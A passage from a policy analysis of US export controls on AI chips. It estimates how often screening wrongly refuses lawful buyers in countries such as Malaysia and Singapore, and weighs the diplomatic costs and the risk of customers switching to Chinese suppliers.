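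Denials alone are a poor measure of how many legitimate buyers are refused. According to Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Denied Just 3 Korea Export Applications Over Last 3 Years* (2025), the State Department, which licenses arms exports, received nearly 3,000 applications for South Korea over three years. It approved about 82 percent, denied three, and returned nearly all the rest, roughly 500, because they were incomplete or officials needed more information. Many of those exporters presumably corrected and resubmitted their applications, so counting every return as a lost sale would also be misleading.

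A July 2026 letter from members of the Senate Banking Committee cites reports that BIS was holding applications for routine business indefinitely. A buyer that gives up in the eighth month of waiting loses its order just as it would after a denial, but the records show no denial.

Sellers may well account for the largest share of refusals, because they fear penalties more than they value one doubtful order. These refusals are also the hardest to count, since a seller can refuse a buyer by not answering emails.

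### The base-rate calculation

The number of lawful buyers a screen stops depends heavily on what share of all buyers are lawful. In an invented but plausible example, sellers and BIS screen 10,000 orders, 3 percent of which are headed for diversion. The screen catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest.

- Of the 300 bad orders, the screen stops 240 and misses 60.
- Of the 9,700 good orders, it stops 485.

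The screen stops 725 orders, and 67 percent of them are lawful. This share is high even though the screen clears 95 percent of lawful orders, because lawful orders outnumber bad ones 32 to 1.

The general formula is:

Share of flags that are wrong = f × (1 − d) ÷ [f × (1 − d) + c × d]

Here d is the share of orders headed for diversion, c is the share of those that the screen catches, and f is the share of lawful orders that it wrongly flags. The next table keeps c at 80 percent and varies d and f.

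| Diversion rate (d) | Error rate (f) | Bad orders stopped | Lawful orders stopped | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 240 | 485 | 67% |
| 1% | 5% | 80 | 495 | 86% |
| 10% | 5% | 800 | 450 | 36% |
| 3% | 1% | 240 | 97 | 29% |
| 3% | 10% | 240 | 970 | 80% |

The diversion rate and the error rate both have a large effect on the share of flags that are wrong, but the number of lawful orders stopped depends almost entirely on the error rate. That number falls only from 495 to 450 when diversion rises tenfold, from 1 to 10 percent, but it rises from 97 to 970 when the error rate rises tenfold. The error rate therefore matters more for estimating costs, while the diversion rate matters more for judging whether the screen is worth having. At 1 percent diversion, the screen stops about six lawful orders for each bad one, and at 10 percent it stops about half as many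 lawful orders as bad ones.

A seller or BIS can also check flagged orders again before refusing them. Suppose a site visit clears 80 percent of the lawful buyers among the 725 flagged orders and wrongly clears 10 percent of the bad ones. Screening then blocks only 97 lawful orders and still stops 216 bad ones. The other 388 lawful buyers get their servers late, which moves them from this cost category to the previous one. However, this would take 725 visits, and BIS made 54 pre-shipment checks worldwide in fiscal 2025. The second check may also repeat the mistakes of the first, because a start-up with no track record can look suspicious both on paper and in person.

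The estimator also has to convert refused orders into refused buyers. If each seller independently and wrongly refuses 5 percent of lawful buyers, a buyer that tries three sellers has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being refused by all of them. Among 9,700 lawful buyers, that is about one company. If all three sellers use the same ownership database and the same list of warning signs, they will refuse the same buyers, and up to 485 companies could be shut out. The actual number is probably between these two, and closer to 485 than sellers might think, because BIS gives them all the same guidance.

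### What the licensing figures show

BIS approved 85 percent of nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023, TTNews reports, so it did not approve about 5,700. The approval rate for exports to China was lower in fiscal 2018 through 2022. Licensing officers decided 189,814 applications in those years, of which the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) counted 24,048 for China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says* reports that officers approved 17,801 of the China applications, or 74 percent.

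These rates cover everything from valves to aircraft parts, but they allow a rough estimate. If the November 2026 rule led to 1,000 applications a year and 15 percent failed, as in fiscal 2023, there would be 150 failures. If 3 percent of the applications came from buyers planning diversion and BIS stopped all of them, they would account for 30 of the failures, leaving 120 others. Some of the 120 would have another legal problem, such as a large Chinese tenant, and others would succeed on a second attempt, so 120 is a first estimate of lost buyers and is probably too high.

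The auditors examined 76 of the approved China applications and found that officials had followed the regulations in approving all of them. They did not examine a similar sample of refusals. The government typically checks for bad approvals because wrongly refusing a legitimate cloud company doesn't cause the scandal that a smuggled chip does. The latest annual report from the Bureau of Industry and Security even presents a drop in approvals as an achievement, contrasting more than 2,100 licenses that the Biden administration granted for blacklisted companies with 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. Those companies are a special case, but an official who reads the report will not conclude that refusing too often is a problem.

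The same report gives the number of applications in 2025 and the average wait, but not how many BIS approved, denied or returned. A law passed in 2025 requires more detailed reports to Congress. These cover end-use checks and applications that involve two BIS blacklists, according to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*. They will not help to count lawful buyers in Malaysia, who are on neither list. Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025) notes that the reports are also exempt from public disclosure.

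Other governments publish more. ECJU, the British licensing office, has released licensing decisions for every quarter since 2008, according to its *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026). EU members reported 487 denials and 18,549 individual licenses in 2024 for goods with both civilian and military uses, according to the European Commission's *Komisjoni aruanne Euroopa Parlamendile ja nõukogule*. Denials were therefore about 2.6 percent of the combined total. This figure leaves out returned and abandoned applications, so it is weak evidence that Europe refuses far fewer buyers than the United States.

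The dollar value of refused licenses is an even worse guide. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported BIS data showing that the agency denied, revoked or returned 1,293 China-related licenses worth $545 billion, an average of about $420 million each. Applicants can request permission to sell much more than they expect to ship, so this total is a poor measure of lost sales.

### What inspections and blacklists add

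An end-use check is a visit by US officials to a foreign buyer. BIS completed 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025, 1,786 of them after delivery, but has not published the results. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) gives results for 676 checks from fiscal 2022 and 2023, which mainly concerned Russia or Belarus.

| Rating | Meaning | Checks | Share |
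|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The buyer is using the goods as the rules require | 544 | 80% |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of diversion or another violation | 38 | 6% |
| Unverified | The official could not complete the check | 94 | 14% |

BIS chose these checks by looking for risky shipments, so they are roughly comparable to the flags in the invented example. The share of suspicions that were wrong was 80 percent if every unverified buyer was a smuggler and 94 percent if every one was honest, both higher than the example's 67 percent.

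There are good reasons not to apply them directly to AI chips. The goods were different, and an honest buyer loses the order if it is refused but only a morning if it is checked. BIS staff also chose shipments inconsistently, with one specialist looking at the past year's transactions and another going back five years. Some of the favorable ratings may be too generous because BIS notifies foreign governments or companies before a visit. The auditors also found that BIS's case system lacked supporting documents for 111 of the 157 checks they reviewed.

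A company can fail a check without being guilty. In the State Department's separate program for arms exports, refusal to cooperate was the most common cause of an unfavorable finding in fiscal 2025, with 55 cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. Officials could not confirm the order or the receipt of goods in 20 cases and could not confirm that the foreign party existed in nine. A company may refuse a visit because it is hiding something or because its customers forbid visitors in the server room.

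As another comparison, BIS reported 705 shipment detentions and 232 seizures in fiscal 2025. If every seizure began as a detention in the same year, 67 percent of the detained shipments did not end in seizure, apparently because the goods did not warrant it. The match with the invented example is a coincidence, and the figures include firearms and aircraft parts.

BIS puts some buyers it can't verify on its Unverified List. Sellers then can't use license exceptions for those buyers and must obtain a signed statement for sales that need no license. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted on 35 Entities* explains that a company can be listed because officials couldn't finish a check for reasons outside the US government's control. The list also understates how many buyers failed a check, since only eight of the 94 unverified checks in the audit led to a listing.

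Removals from the Unverified List give some indication of how often BIS clears the companies it lists. In one July update, BIS removed seven companies because it had verified them and moved an eighth to the more serious Entity List (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 13 Entities Added to Unverified List*). Seven out of eight can't be treated as the list's error rate, because honest companies have the most reason to ask for another check, while a shell company will close and register under a new name.

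Little public data exists on refusals of AI chip buyers. BIS has not published an approval rate for AI chip license applications, a count of denied and returned applications by country, or the results of checks on data centers. Nobody collects data on refusals by sellers. Any estimate of wrongful refusals therefore has to be a range, and whoever makes it should say which inputs are assumptions.

### Screening by country or by buyer

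In the November 2026 rule, BIS says the five listed countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in one passage and calls that risk "unacceptable" in another, but gives no diversion rate in either. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), a review of the rule by the small news site Bureaucracy Times, found no country-by-country account of the evidence.

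Some evidence of diversion through other countries is public. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. Cotton (2025), in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, called Malaysia a high-risk transshipment point, and Megaspeed is based in Singapore. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore's government responded that the country is a "trusted international business hub" and does not condone evasion. None of this evidence concerns Brazil. BIS may have intelligence that it can't release, but without it outsiders cannot tell whether Brazil belongs on the list.

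To see why that evidence matters, suppose that in the earlier example 2,000 of the 10,000 orders come from the five countries, where 9 percent are bad, and the other 8,000 come from places where 1.5 percent are bad. There are still 300 bad orders, and the screen still catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of legitimate orders.

| Policy | Bad orders stopped | Lawful orders stopped | Share of refusals that are wrong |
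|---|---|---|---|
| Screen orders from the five countries | 144 | 91 | 39% |
| Screen orders from everywhere else | 96 | 394 | 80% |
| Refuse the five countries altogether | 180 | 1,820 | 91% |

Concentrating the screening in the five countries makes sense if diversion is six times as common there. If the rate is 3 percent everywhere, singling out those countries gains nothing, and the same screening there stops 48 orders that would have been diverted and 97 lawful ones.

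The November rule is written as a screen rather than a ban, but its effect depends on how quickly BIS decides applications. If officials leave most of them undecided, the outcome moves from the first row of the table toward the last, even though no one chose a ban.

Country screening takes officials little time, because a destination is one line on a form, whereas ownership can take days to trace. It is also harder to evade in one respect, because a smuggler who can register a new company in a week can't move a data center out of Malaysia. But he can give a false address in the Philippines. If half of the bad orders in the example moved to other countries, the screen would stop 72 bad orders in the five countries and still refuse 91 lawful ones, so 56 percent of its refusals would be wrong.

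Screening by buyer limits the harm to the companies under suspicion. For example, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Expanded to More Chinese, Russian, Other Entities* reports that one November update to the Entity List named two companies in Malaysia and one in Singapore, along with others in Türkiye, Russia, China and India. Other Malaysian buyers carried on as before. Suspicious companies also turn up in places that no country list would include. Of the 18 companies that BIS added to the Unverified List in April 2025, six were in Finland and five in China, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Adds and Removes Persons from the Unverified List* (2025). None was in the five countries, although the Unverified List covers all kinds of goods.

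Buyer screening works only if officials can identify the bad buyers. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, a Chinese company that BIS approved to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Its office near Beijing appeared vacant, and corporate records linked its owners to a fund on the trade blacklist. An agency can evidently miss a case like this while it holds up routine orders from elsewhere, so a high number of refusals does not show that the right buyers are being refused.

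Cotton's letter suggests a mixture of the two. He wanted the United States to help Malaysia screen investors and owners itself, and he proposed faster customs clearance for chips with anti-diversion features. Malaysian officials can look up a local company's owners more easily than BIS can, and faster clearance would give honest buyers something in return for the extra checks. The plan depends on Malaysia wanting to find the smugglers, and Cotton credited its officials with having begun to do so.

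### What a refused buyer can do

When BIS intends to deny a license, it must tell the applicant why, as far as national security allows, and describe any changes that would make approval possible. The applicant has 20 days to respond, and can appeal a final denial to the Under Secretary within 45 days. The current Under Secretary was reportedly screening all applications himself, so an appeal may well go to the person who made the original decision. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the court review that usually applies to government agencies.

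The applicant is normally the seller, so the buyer depends on it to appeal a refusal. A server maker with other customers waiting has little reason to spend money on an appeal. A buyer in this position can do more by giving the seller better material for a new application, such as audited ownership records, a list of tenants or an offer to accept inspections.

When BIS returns an application, the obvious response is to resubmit it, since BIS has usually asked for something specific. If BIS doesn't respond or a seller refuses the order, there is no formal remedy, because BIS has made no decision that can be appealed. The buyer can look for another seller. A company in one of the five countries can also comment on the rule, but otherwise has to hope that its government negotiates an exemption.

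A committee of several departments decides which companies are blacklisted on the Entity List. It can add a company by majority vote (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), but removal requires a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list even after all the others want it removed.

Added safeguards have worked for buyers with money and political support. G42 and Humain received their approvals under security conditions that their governments negotiated with Washington. A cloud company in Jakarta can offer similar safeguards on a smaller scale, but it will not have the same political support.

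### When refusals proved right or wrong

Well-documented cases of wrongful refusal are rare. A refused company has little reason to publicize the fact, since its lenders might take fright.

KPMG's *U.S. BIS removes entity, aliases from Entity List* (2025) describes a listing that BIS reversed. In November 2025, the agency removed one entity and six aliases of another, all listed under China, after it received commitments to improve compliance and additional information indicated that they posed no significant risk. Because the agency relied partly on those commitments, it is unclear whether the original listing was a mistake or the companies had changed.

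The Gulf projects are the clearest large example of buyers who were stalled but later received chips. Security terms were part of what made their approval possible, so the approvals don't prove that the early caution was wrong. It seems fairest to count these cases as delays rather than wrongful refusals.

Some suspicions have also proved justified. BIS judged this to be so for the company it moved from the Unverified List to the Entity List. In another case from the 2026 audit, a company did not respond to a request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods were supposedly going. A seller would have been right to refuse it. A BIS officer recommended listing the company, but nobody followed up.

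Megaspeed is harder to classify. A lender that dropped it in early November 2026 would have felt vindicated when the company was blacklisted later that month. But the lenders that became nervous at the same time also held back loans to other Malaysian projects, and nothing public suggests that most of those projects had done anything wrong.

BIS could replace much of this guesswork with data by having a new team review a random sample of its refusals and returns, as auditors did with its approvals. If the team reviewed 200 cases and would have approved 60, the agency could estimate that about 30 percent of these decisions were doubtful, plus or minus six points. BIS could also approve a few borderline orders at random, on condition that the buyers accept location checks and inspections, and see how many of the chips stay where they should. Some chips might be diverted, but this is the only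 way to observe what borderline buyers do with chips they would normally be refused.

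## Judging the diplomatic cost with countries building AI hubs

When BIS delays or refuses export licenses for cloud builders in a friendly country, their government may raise the matter with Washington. The damage to relations is hard to measure. Ministers' speeches are a poor guide to it, because a prime minister can criticize a US rule in parliament while his customs service helps to enforce it.

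### A test based on what governments do

It is safer to set the complaints aside and count changes in behavior. Four kinds are concrete enough to date and check.

| Change | What to look for | How to value it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn concession | The government drops an export permit or leaves an agreement | What the United States gained from it each year |
| Blocked inspection | US officials can't visit sites that they could visit before | More diversion, and lawful orders that nobody can clear |
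| Purchase moved elsewhere | A state buyer cancels an American order | The seller's lost profit, counted once, under substitution |
| New trade barrier | A tariff, ban or procurement rule against American goods or services | Lost American sales |

A diplomatic loss must also be caused by the chip rule to count as one of its costs, and that will be hard to show here. On November 25, six days after the rule took effect, the US Trade Representative found the industrial practices of 14 economies unreasonable, and the administration proposed new tariffs on them. The 14 include Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand (Prokerala, *Singapore PM calls US excess-capacity tariff case 'misguided and wrong'*, 2026). If one of these countries cancels an American order next spring, the reason could be either the chip rule or the tariff dispute.

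Comparing more countries would help separate the effect of the chip rule from that of the proposed tariffs. South Korea and Vietnam face the tariffs but are not among the five countries in the chip rule, while Brazil is one of the five but is not part of this tariff case. If Malaysia and Singapore become less cooperative and South Korea and Vietnam don't, the chip rule is the more likely cause.

New cooperation should be subtracted from the rule's diplomatic cost to the United States. For example, a government that starts sharing customs records because of the rule lowers that cost, even if it resents having to share them.

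A government that stops cooperating can also hurt its own companies. In the earlier screening example, 2,000 orders from the five countries led to 144 justified flags and 91 mistaken ones. If site visits clear 80 percent of the wrongly flagged buyers, 73 of the 91 get their servers, though the visits also wrongly clear about 14 bad orders. If the five governments barred American inspectors and BIS refused every flagged order, those 73 buyers, most of them local companies, would not get their servers.

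### Malaysia's record

Malaysia made its first concession 16 months before the rule. Since July 2025, US-origin AI chips have needed a Malaysian permit to leave the country, Teoh reports. But Malaysia doesn't license imports of AI chips or require data centers to disclose their end users. Its customs officers can stop a declared re-export, but they have no record of whether a server delivered to Johor is still there.

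The second concession came in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which the two governments signed in October 2025. Malaysia promised to align with US export controls and to keep its companies from undermining them by supplying what American firms may not. It also promised not to ban or limit rare earth exports to the United States. In return, Washington held its tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19 percent and exempted some products. The US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs behind this bargain in February 2026, which gave Malaysia less reason to keep its promises. If Malaysia lets the export control terms lapse, the court ruling may be a bigger reason than the chip rule.

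In November 2026, Malaysia's position on Megaspeed changed within eight days. On November 10 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that the company's local arm was not under investigation, because no foreign authority had sent credible evidence or a formal request. Three days later his ministry denied that it had cleared the company and said it was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country. By November 18, two days after BIS announced its rule, Malaysia was investigating.

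Johari also told data center operators to comply with the US rule, which he said would give investors "clear direction". But according to AsiaOne, he said Malaysia had yet to receive evidence of illegal re-exports by data center tenants, and he wanted to see the shipping manifests before accusing anyone. Officials were also asking the US embassy how the rule treats data centers that serve third parties (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). The next day a deputy minister announced a review of AI chip shipments, with help from customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

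After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, accounts differed on how firmly Malaysia asked its data centers to stop dealing with them. Goh (2026), in *US AI chip blacklist*, says the government urged operators to cut ties, while The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) describes an order to all 117 approved projects. An order with penalties would be a real concession, but advice might change little because a Malaysian company that supplied American chips to a blacklisted firm would already risk US penalties.

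On December 1, Johari asked Washington for the names of the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. He told parliament that Malaysia could hardly enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that the authorities were struggling because they lacked customer records. Malaysia could collect these names itself by licensing imports, so the complaint is partly about a gap in its own law. But the request is also easy to grant, because BIS now receives license applications for non-American buyers and reports from suppliers on American ones, which will give it most of the names for new shipments. US law keeps license information confidential but lets the Commerce Secretary release it in the national interest.

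The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia could accept a US condition that American companies making chips in Malaysia export them only to the United States. He said it would not let Washington stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) presents his remarks as a response to the chip rule, but BIS's summary of the rule contains no such condition on chips made in Malaysia, so Anwar was probably describing wider trade negotiations. He limited what Malaysia would concede in future without withdrawing any existing concession.

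On December 6, Anwar ordered two ministers to ask chip manufacturers how the restrictions would affect them, since tens of thousands of workers could be involved. He called the matter "quite worrying" but under control, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). He had raised it with Singapore and wanted the members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional bloc, to adopt a common position. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) quotes him as saying this would strengthen their arguments.

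So far, none of the four changes in the test has shown up in Malaysia, and the government has done more to help enforcement than it did before November. The rule can't be the only reason, because the Megaspeed scandal broke just before it and would have put pressure on Malaysia anyway.

Seventeen days is also a short time, and a government that is still negotiating has good reason to hold back threats. The next date to watch is February 17, when Malaysian operators without a license will have to give up their large Chinese tenants. A joint ASEAN position would matter more than another critical speech, because a country that fears being punished alone may be willing to withhold cooperation alongside its neighbors.

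### What Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil can offer

The other four governments have different things to bargain with. The table covers the main ones.

| Country | What it can offer | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Inspections at home, invoices and company records | Those records, and the time of its police and customs officers |
| Thailand | Inspections and shipment records | Consent to inspections, or government contracts for American clouds |
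| Indonesia | A large market and access to nickel | Mineral exports |
| Brazil | Land, renewable power and access to rare earths | Mineral projects, or tax breaks for American data centers |

Singapore responded fastest. It first said that two ministries were studying the rule and looking for ways to secure "trusted access", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Its digital minister and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler of BIS met on November 17 and agreed to work on practical arrangements. A week later, according to The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026), the two governments were setting up a mechanism to help enforce the US controls.

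Singapore has let US inspectors in before. Tham (2026), in *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, describes a June 2025 visit to Megaspeed in which BIS officials checked goods, documents and end use. The United States blacklisted the company 17 months later, so access alone doesn't settle a case quickly. Singapore's authorities complain that they received little information or assistance from US officials during their 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies.

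Inspections in Singapore can cover only a small part of the trade. Tham reports that, according to Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, the vast majority of the advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Yew (2026), in *S'pore welcomes genuine Chinese investments, but not abuse of its trusted position*, reports Wong's view that Singapore can't enforce US rules in other countries but can share information. An invoice in Singapore can lead investigators to a server in Malaysia or Indonesia, so losing access to such records would probably harm enforcement more than losing a few local inspections.

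Thailand has reacted mildly. Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026) reports that the central bank expects a limited effect, though its forecast is conditional. The longer-term risk is that Thai operators come to see the rule as unfair competition. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) notes that the licensing exemption could give American cloud companies an advantage while other operators' costs rise. If Thai operators persuaded their government to reserve public contracts for local clouds, that would be a new trade barrier plausibly linked to the rule.

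Indonesia began by reviewing the rule's effects, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026). By November 27, its digital minister had prepared three measures in response (Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026)). A few days later, the United States said it was ready to cooperate with Indonesia on secure AI exports (Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026)).

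Indonesia has little leverage within the AI industry. A deputy minister said in July that the country was "nowhere" in the global AI supply chain (Juwita 2026, *Indonesia 'nowhere' in global AI supply chain, deputy minister says*). But Indonesia mines more than half of the world's nickel, and in July 2025 it promised to lift its restrictions on exports of critical minerals to the United States. Breaking that promise would be a withdrawn concession, and it would hurt the United States much more than anything Indonesia could do with servers.

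Public evidence about Brazil's response is limited. Brazil has large rare earth reserves to bargain with, and a planned TikTok data center in the state of Ceará gives it a Chinese-owned customer to protect. TikTok's recommendation software might qualify for an exception from the rule's tenant requirement, but a Brazilian operator would still need a license for new chips. Relations with Washington were already poor after the steep tariffs of 2025, so an analyst should be cautious about attributing any new dispute to the chip rule, and should record Brazil's diplomatic cost as unknown rather than zero.

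### What the Gulf states gave for chips

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia show how much a government may concede when it badly wants American chips. The terms fall into three groups.

Before Microsoft invested in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, and had begun to replace its Huawei equipment. Microsoft's president joined G42's board, and the two companies gave security assurances to the U.S. and Emirati governments. In Saudi Arabia, the chief executive of Humain said the company would not buy from Huawei.

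In May 2025 the UAE agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to those of the United States and to guard against chip diversion. American cloud companies were to operate much of the computing capacity on the new Abu Dhabi campus. When the Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42 and Humain that November, it required both companies to meet strict security and reporting conditions.

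The UAE also agreed to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large as its own new ones. This commitment and the requirement to match chip purchases with investment in the United States made the Gulf deal partly about investment. That investment doesn't prevent servers from being resold, so an estimate of what enforcement gained should leave it out.

The ownership terms are the best evidence of American bargaining power. G42 gave up profitable Chinese holdings before it received the chips it wanted. Malaysia's prime minister acknowledged a similar dependence on December 1, telling parliament that the country had "no other choice" but to work with American companies to advance its semiconductor industry.

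But the Gulf governments also had bargaining power, because they could offer capital and cheap energy on a scale few countries can match. The US eased its terms over time, and G42 eventually no longer needed licenses, according to Senator Warren. Malaysia and Indonesia can't pay for American data centers. The Gulf states also negotiated specific terms in return for specific approvals, whereas BIS imposed a license requirement on the five countries before it began discussing terms.

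The UAE lost by accepting these concessions and the United States gained, so whether they count as a diplomatic cost depends on whether one is measuring harm to allied AI projects or to American interests. The American gain may not last if the Emiratis later try to reduce their dependence on a supplier that can set such terms.

### Objections to the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tested how allies react when the United States ranks them. Its top tier included ten members of the European Union and left out the other 17, among them Poland, Austria and Portugal. A cloud company in Berlin could buy chips with few limits, but a competitor in Poland could not, although both operate in the EU's single market.

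The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out. Two of its senior members, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said they were concerned about restrictions on some member states and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Polish officials also protested. Poland buys large amounts of American weapons and hosts American troops, so being put in the second tier looked like a judgment on its reliability. Israel, Switzerland and India were in the same tier.

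BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it. It cited damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had placed in the second tier, so the objections played at least some part in the decision, though they were probably not decisive on their own. BIS also cited burdens on American companies, Nvidia and Oracle had campaigned against the rule, and the new administration had little attachment to its predecessor's policy. President Trump was also in the Gulf that week, announcing deals that the caps would have obstructed.

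None of the four changes in the test was needed for the objections to succeed. Complaints alone can work when a powerful industry wants the same thing. Because the objections succeeded, nobody found out what Poland or India would have done if the caps had taken effect, so the episode can't be used to estimate the diplomatic cost of a rule that stays in force.

Relations improved afterward. In August 2025 the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with those of the United States. Both plans were part of a larger tariff deal, so we can't credit them to the end of the caps. But they suggest that allies may accept strict security terms more readily than a low rank.

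The November 2026 rule provokes fewer governments because it names five countries, while the earlier rule put limits on well over a hundred. A Polish data center with no large Chinese tenant, for example, needs no license. The shorter list probably does considerably less diplomatic harm. It also leaves the five with fewer allies in their argument with Washington, and they may feel more strongly that they in particular have been accused.

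### Promoting American AI while threatening its buyers

The United States is also trying to sell more AI abroad. A July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose packages of chips, data systems, AI models, security and applications for foreign customers. The government can support the chosen packages with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. In its press release on the November rule, BIS says the country is committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes".

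Some of the intended customers are also partners in Pax Silica, a US-led group that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to data centers. Singapore was among the first countries to join, and the UAE and Qatar followed in January 2026. Eleven months after Singapore joined, BIS listed it as a country with a high risk of diversion.

The two policies can be consistent, since a government may want to sell to every honest buyer and still check buyers where smugglers are active. The exemption for American-owned data centers promotes one kind of export, because a Thai bank can still rent from an American cloud while a Thai cloud builder waits. But partners who joined to own AI infrastructure may conclude that Washington would rather they rent it. That would make a promise of access less attractive in the next negotiation, a real diplomatic loss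 even though no one can say when it would occur.

Under the rule, BIS may respond to a country that tolerates evasion with import restrictions, more chip license requirements, a lower status for the country in the export control system, or blacklistings and temporary export bans for the companies involved. Import restrictions could hurt businesses outside the chip trade, such as furniture makers and glove factories. Anwar put Malaysia's exports to the United States at RM100 billion, or about $24 billion. A 10 percent duty on those exports would total $2.4 billion a year if trade volumes stayed the same, and American buyers would pay part of it through higher prices.

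Such a threat may persuade a government to act when a polite request would not. But BIS's summary of the rule doesn't define "tolerate." Malaysia doesn't require data centers to name their end users, and an American official could call that tolerance or an ordinary gap in the law. A government that can't tell what would trigger the penalty may do more than the rule requires, or may decide that the penalty will come anyway.

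Wong said on November 30 that the United States could always find new reasons to raise tariffs on Singapore if it was determined to. *US claims of Singapore's excess capacity are 'misguided and wrong'* (Subhani, 2026) reports his statement that Singapore would not give up control of its economic and trade policies for a lower rate. Singapore continued to cooperate on chips, which his remarks did not address. But they suggest that adding a tariff threat to a chip rule may produce less cooperation than the size of the tariff implies.

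### How firm rules could help honest hubs

Supporters of firm enforcement can reply that this leaves out the benefits to friendly governments. A hub with a reputation for smuggling has trouble attracting careful customers and lenders, and an outside check may restore their confidence. Singapore's leaders say they want to protect the country's reputation as a trusted place to do business. Lenders in Malaysia had been waiting for Washington to clarify its position, and a local banker told Teoh that no lender will lend to a company once the United States starts investigating it. An operator with a BIS license could show its bank that American officials had reviewed and approved its owners and tenants.

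We can weigh this benefit against the cost of waiting for a license. Suppose a bank lends $250 million for the 5,000 chips in the earlier example and sees a 3 percent chance that the builder will be blacklisted. If it would then lose half the loan, its expected loss is $3.75 million. If a license reduced the chance to 0.5 percent, the expected loss would fall to about $0.6 million, so the license would be worth roughly $3.1 million to the bank and builder together. Delay costs this builder $170,000 a day, so the license pays for itself if it adds no more than about 18 days. BIS has recently taken far longer.

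The reply defends licensing individual companies better than it defends listing countries. Licensing lets BIS distinguish honest operators from dishonest ones, whereas listing a country puts them all under the same suspicion until BIS decides their cases. For the listing to build trust, governments need to know how to get their countries removed. BIS's summary explains how the Commerce Secretary can add a country but gives no standard for removing one.

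BIS could keep such a standard short by asking a country only to record AI chip imports, admit inspectors and prosecute false declarations. Singapore has already admitted inspectors and investigated suspected false declarations. Malaysia's main gap is the import record, and its trade minister has just asked Washington to help fill it.

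## Testing the claim that strict rules send customers to Chinese suppliers

A Malaysian cloud builder that waits months for a US license, or never gets one, could buy Chinese chips instead. The chip industry's main argument against strict enforcement is that many customers will do this and won't come back.

Suppose the builder orders Ascend chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. Huawei spends the profit on developing better chips. The builder's engineers learn Huawei's software and report its faults, which helps Huawei fix them before the next customer arrives. When the servers wear out, the builder orders from Huawei again because going back to Nvidia would mean rewriting its programs.

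The Semiconductor Industry Association warned in January 2025 that the AI Diffusion Rule risked "ceding strategic markets to our competitors." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants "extremely selective" controls. According to Mills's summary of the argument, broad controls push other countries to build their own technology and cost American companies the revenue that funds their research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack."

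How long the loss lasts matters as much as how many customers leave. If a customer that switches has a chance r of staying with the Chinese supplier at each later purchase, and every order is the same size, then:

Expected lost sales = first order ÷ (1 − r)

For a $20 million order, the loss is $25 million if r is 20 percent and $100 million if r is 80 percent.

The argument requires five things to be true of the same buyer:

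- A Chinese company has chips to export.
- The chips can do the buyer's work.
- The buyer's engineers can use the software.
- The price is competitive once electricity is included.
- The buyer accepts the political risk.

### Which customers could switch

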